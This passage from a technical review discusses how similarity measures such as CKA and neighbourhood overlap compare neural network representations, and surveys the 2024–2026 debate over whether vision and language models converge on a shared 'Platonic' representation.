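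However, the effect on behaviour was small and appeared on blurred images. Computing RSA and CKA on those images too would show whether the measures fail to detect the difference or whether clean digits don't reveal it. A measure that pairs individual units should detect the specialisation directly. One such measure, soft matching, also did well in the test by Wu and colleagues, with a d′ of 3.59.

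Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure matters much less when the task is hard. They prove that if two networks with ReLU or similar units match up to a linear map at two neighbouring layers, the individual units in the earlier layer must also match, apart from their order and scale, provided the task uses them. For example, if a layer has 100 units and networks of that design need at least 60 of them to solve the task, at least 60 units must have a match in the other network. This is because a ReLU's output bends at a particular point, and a linear map cannot remove the bend or move it to another unit.

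The theorem doesn't contradict the MNIST result. Recognising digits is easy, so a network probably has many more units than it needs and can organise them in different ways. The exact version of the theorem also assumes a perfect linear match at both layers, whereas real networks match only approximately. Another version allows approximate matches, but the number of units it guarantees depends on the size of the mismatch and on how many units the task requires, which is hard to determine for a large network.

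## Whether different networks arrive at the same neighbourhoods

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups studied largely the same image and language models and reached different conclusions. One group concluded that the models were converging on a single representation of the world, another that they were converging only on which inputs are neighbours, and a third that they share little beyond broad categories. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which layers the groups compared, which measure they used and how many inputs they searched for neighbours.

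### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same world, and larger models with more training data recover more of it. A vision model and a language model should therefore become more alike even if neither has seen the other's data.

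Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised network that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. For two observations a and b, it ends up with vectors whose dot product is

f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and c is a constant. If they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the first term is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Suppose every image corresponded to exactly one caption and every caption to one image. The probabilities would then be the same for images and captions, so a vision model and a language model would have the same dot products apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of distances, so the two models would agree on every distance, and both neighbourhood overlap and CKA would be 1.

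Real images and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information. In line with this, agreement rose when they used longer, more detailed captions.

Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours. Models that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks had neighbourhoods more similar to one another's. However, many of the models were trained on synthetic images, so the weaker models may have differed from one another because of their training data.

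The second experiment, which most of the later dispute concerns, compared vision models with language models:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. At each layer of the vision model, record the vector of the class token, an extra token that stands for the whole image. At each layer of the language model, average the caption's token vectors.
3. Cut off unusually large values and scale every vector to length 1.
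4. For every pair of layers, one from each model, calculate the overlap between an image's ten nearest images and its caption's ten nearest captions.
5. Report the highest overlap of any pair of layers.

Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement scores were about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or poor agreement.

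The result depended on the pooling and the measure. Using the last token's vector instead of the average gave no strong sign of agreement, and CKA showed only a very weak trend.

### Two ways to get a high score by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider and deeper networks can score higher on many measures even if they have nothing in common.

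The effect of width is easiest to calculate for two unrelated spaces, each with d uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. The coordinates of one space have d² covariances with those of the other. With n inputs, each covariance has an average squared value of 1/(n − 1) by chance, so together they contribute d²/(n − 1) to the numerator of CKA. After normalisation, chance alone gives a CKA of about d/(n + d), which is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n.

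Neighbourhood overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width. The table gives both chance levels for 1,024 inputs and k = 10.

| Width of both layers | CKA by chance | Neighbourhood overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

CKA rises because random vectors in a very wide space are almost at right angles to each other, so each vector's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others. This is true in any wide space, so the two tables of dot products look alike. Real layers usually have lower chance levels than these because a few directions hold much of their variance.

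Taking the highest score across all pairs of layers favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs to compare. Two networks with two layers each give 4 comparisons, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384. If all the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the highest would be about one standard deviation above the mean in the first case and about four in the second. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

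### Correcting a score by shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when the images and captions don't belong together:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, recalculate all the scores and again keep the highest.
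3. Repeat the second step K times, for example 500.
4. Sort T and the K shuffled results from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value 95% of the way up the list, which is the 476th of 501.
5. The corrected score is (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Perfect agreement still scores 1, and unrelated models score above zero at most 5% of the time. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score would not be enough, because this would again select pairs that scored high by chance.

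The correction can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one has a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their corrected scores are 0.13 and 0.09, so the small model now scores higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. The Procrustes figures cover only the four DINOv2 vision models.

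| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships, meaning which inputs are near which. The paper that proposed it concluded that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears.

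"Disappears" is too strong for linear CKA, because the correlation is still positive at 0.45, although that estimate is uncertain with only 12 language models. All 204 pairs also remained significantly more similar than shuffled ones on both global and local measures. The correction therefore casts doubt on the claim that global similarity grows with capability, but it doesn't show that the models' global arrangements are unrelated.

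### Correcting the best pair of layers can hide a trend

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The highest score and the highest chance level can come from different layers, so the method may subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score.

The made-up example in the table shows how this happens. Layer A has a modest chance level in both a small and a large model, while layer B's chance level rises steeply with model size. For simplicity, the threshold for the best layer is the higher of the two chance levels.

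| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A: score and chance level | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.10 |
| Layer B: score and chance level | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.38 and 0.35 |
| Corrected score, layer A only | 0.22 | **0.33** |
| Corrected score, best layer | **0.18** | 0.08 |

Layer A becomes more similar to the vision model as size increases, but the corrected best score falls because layer B sets the threshold.

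In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed CKA's trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of the individual models. When they chose the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Unbiased CKA already removes most of the inflation caused by width, yet its correlation with capability still fell from 0.65 to about zero after the correction. Most of that drop presumably comes from correcting for the search over layers, the step that Shi and colleagues dispute.

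The shuffling method is still a valid test of whether two models are related at all. To compare the size of the effect across models, it would be better to choose the pair of layers using half of the images and correct that pair's score using the other half. The threshold would then come from the same layers as the score.

### Separating scale from distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that comparing CKA with neighbourhood overlap changes two things at once. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on numerical similarities, whereas neighbourhood overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores how far away they are. Either difference could make the trend disappear.

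They therefore added a global measure that uses only the order of the distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. To build one, we go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link two inputs whenever they aren't already connected through others. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

After the shuffling correction, this score rose with model capability much as neighbourhood overlap did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues concluded that convergence isn't only local.

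That correlation is so high partly because the tree always includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the earlier example of six inputs on a line, where two of the three tight pairs swap places, the trees share three of their five links, a score of 0.6. All three shared links are within pairs, and both links between pairs change, so the score gives no evidence here that the global arrangement is similar.

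Shi and colleagues compared spanning trees from real vision and language models and found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. There were more of the other shared links than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with model size. The spanning trees are therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

### Whether the distances agree

Gröger and colleagues had already claimed that models agree on who the neighbours are but not on how far away they are. To test this, they used kernel CKA with the similarity function

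exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, which makes the value fall off very quickly with distance, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance.

This test is probably too narrow to detect agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, on the same 1,024 images. If the vectors have length 1, as in the original protocol, the squared distance is 0.40 and the formula gives a similarity of about 0.000000002. Each input then counts as similar only to itself, in both models and under any shuffle. With σ = 0.5 the similarity is 0.45, and some agreement did survive the correction at that setting.

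The September study has a better test. You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours, or shared tree links, and gave each a weight according to how well its two distances matched:

w = exp(−|ln(d_X / d_Y)| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two models, each divided by a large typical distance in its own space. τ now sets how much mismatch to tolerate. The table shows the weight for distances of 0.8 and 0.9, and the share of the average corrected score that remained at each setting.

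| τ | Weight for 0.8 and 0.9 | Neighbourhood score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.000008 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

When τ is 1, the weight is the shorter distance divided by the longer one. The weighted score is 85.6% of the unweighted score, which suggests that the models' distances to shared neighbours typically differ by around 15%. This rough agreement may mean little, because distances in a space with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. Shuffling the distances among the shared neighbours would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

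The change in the trend is more informative. When You and colleagues required closer matches, similarity rose less with model capability at both scales. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. The study supports the Aristotelian claim that neighbours converge more clearly than distances, and gives good reason to doubt that scale explains the difference between CKA and neighbourhood overlap. It does not show that the shared relations extend far beyond local neighbourhoods.

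### How local ten neighbours are

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, which may not be very close. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both models because there are few cars to choose from. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

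Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original images and captions as queries but searching much larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 was 0.135 with 1,024 inputs and 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap remained stable only when k grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of its size, which is 150,000 neighbours for 15 million inputs. The trend with language-model capability was also much weaker in a collection of one million.

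Koepke and colleagues raise a problem for both hypotheses. They argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian account is itself coarse, so the neighbourhoods that survive the correction and the global structure that doesn't may both reflect the same overlap in broad categories.

Shi and colleagues reply that scale causes at least part of the drop, because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger collection. This explains why the larger test is harder, but not why pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept a stable overlap as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to differ in how they arrange similar inputs, although an overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level.

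### What remains of the Platonic claim

Defenders of the original hypothesis can reasonably reply to the CKA results that Huh and colleagues had already set CKA aside, because it gives weight to the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their main evidence was neighbourhood overlap, and the correction barely changed its trend. Gröger and colleagues also describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the original, since models with all the same distances between inputs would necessarily have the same neighbours.

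*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also provides some newer support. Although Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend levelled off in recent models, this study found that it continues in newer language models when the captions are informative enough, even after a correction for chance. It also found that vision and language models agree mainly in their later layers, and far less than two models of the same kind do.

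However, defending the hypothesis by neighbours alone means defending a weaker claim than the mathematical argument supports. The argument predicts that models will agree on all distances, while the best evidence concerns only which inputs are neighbours.

More scale may also not close the gap. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that linear maps cannot align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist in larger models. Huh and colleagues had allowed for such a limit when images and text contain different information, so the finding is mainly evidence against the strong version of their hypothesis.

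Complete agreement between models would not show that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data become similar, but argues that their representations cannot converge to the proposed endpoint, because it is a probability distribution over events, not a representation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation is about. For example, if two networks both respond to foxes seen at dusk as they do to dogs, we can't tell from their agreement whether they represent dogs and make the same mistake, or represent a category that includes both. The paper suggests studying how a network uses the representation in a task, which a comparison of neighbours leaves out.
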